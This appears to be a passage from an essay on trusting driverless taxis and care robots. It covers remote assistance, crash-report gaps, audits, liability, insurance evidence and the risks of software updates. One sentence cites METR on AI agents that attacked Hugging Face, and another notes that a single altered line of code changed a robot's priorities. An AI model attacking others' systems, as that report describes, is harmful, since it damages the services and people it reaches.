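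Driverless taxis have human helpers too. Waymo says its cars contact people for more information in unusual situations, which is different from letting those people steer. The federal crash database doesn't record this difference. Teoh and colleagues found that it listed Cruise's driverless crashes as having a remote operator or assistant and Waymo's as having no operator, although Waymo is known to use remote assistance. Someone relying on the database alone would wrongly conclude that only Cruise had people on call.

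### Checks from outside

Most families can't inspect a robot's software or its makers' motives, but they may be able to rely on someone who can. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practices. The company also prepares a safety case, which is a formal argument, supported by test results, that a system is safe enough to release. To produce these documents, a company must commit itself to claims that somebody can check. Their value as evidence depends on who set the standard and whether the auditor is free to report bad news.

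Standards can also cover the evidence. Researchers from Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and elsewhere have agreed on a checklist for comparing driverless cars with human drivers, and Waymo says the checklist is becoming an international standard. A common method would make it harder for a company to choose the comparison that makes it look best.

Public oversight is less orderly. American regulators have required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021, but mainly to find defects, and they don't require companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents, and about a quarter of those weren't crashes, didn't happen on public roads or happened with the automation off. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer "on a limited scale", and the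 institute wants better federal monitoring. Axios reports that a bill on automated vehicles has stalled in Congress.

A regulator can take a dangerous machine off the road without knowing its motive. For its action on freeways, California had to establish only that the taxis kept having problems in construction zones. Investigators may still need to know a machine's motive to prevent the next incident, as METR argued about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

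No certificate of trustworthiness will satisfy everyone. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) argues that people can't agree on what "trustworthy AI" means because they start from different views of the world. Some treat trust as something to measure, while others treat it as a social contract, a question of power, or something people verify in everyday life. The residents of a nursing home might accept an auditor's figures for a robot's error rate and still object that nobody asked them whether they wanted the robot.

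Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if it has no good will. Suppose a weak gripper will injure 20 patients, each entitled to £50,000, and replacing it would cost £600,000. A company that expects to pay every claim will replace the gripper, because the injuries would cost it £1 million. But if only half the patients can prove the robot was at fault, the company expects to pay £500,000 and saves money by doing nothing. A family's right to see the robot's log, which could help prove fault, may therefore matter as much as its right to sue.

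The prospect of compensation also makes depending on a machine less reckless, though money won't undo an injury and a bankrupt manufacturer won't pay. Aroyo and colleagues say research on overtrust should cover liability, among other subjects, since the law determines how makers, owners and users share the risk. Liability doesn't create good will, because the company, like the sexist employer, is careful only on account of the law.

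Insurers' assessments of risk are useful evidence because insurers lose money when they misjudge it. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than for human drivers. Waymo took part in the research, which weakens the evidence.

### When the software changes

A record, an explanation and an audit all concern the software that was running at the time. Koopman says his estimate of 300 million miles rests on the very favourable assumption that updates never create new defects. Waymo's comparison combines crashes from all its software releases because each release has too few miles to be assessed separately. Combining them is a reasonable way to judge whether the taxis have reduced crashes so far, but it can't show whether the latest release is safe.

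Suppose the care robot has gone 1,000 nights without missing a dose, which gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the chance that it misses one on a given night. It then receives an update and works perfectly for another 30 nights. If the update changed only the colour of the screen, the first 1,000 nights are still good evidence. If it replaced the planner, the daughter has only the last 30 nights as evidence, and the upper bound rises to 10 per cent. She may not know which kind of update it was.

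Even a small chance of a bad update can matter more than the robot's normal failure rate. Suppose the robot normally misses one dose in 1,000, but one update in 20 introduces a fault that makes it miss one in ten. The chance of a missed dose on the night after an update is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

This is six times the usual rate, although 19 updates in 20 do no harm at all.

A software update can change many robots overnight. Nurses change too, but rarely that quickly and never all at once. An update can also change a robot's priorities without changing how it looks or sounds, as a single altered line of code did to Vanderelst and Winfield's helpful robot.

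The same arrangement lets a company correct a fault everywhere at once. Waymo recalled its software after its taxis drove past the stop signs on school buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer*. But a company can wrongly believe it has fixed a fault. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, reports that in some cases a software fix didn't solve the problem.

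A manufacturer could reduce the risk by trying each update on some of its robots first, and the family could ask to be among the last to receive it. A thousand robots that each give one dose a night will give 3,000 doses in three nights. If they miss none, the upper bound on the rate of missed doses is 0.1 per cent. A three-night trial would probably reveal a gripper that drops pills, but not a fault that appears only when the power fails.
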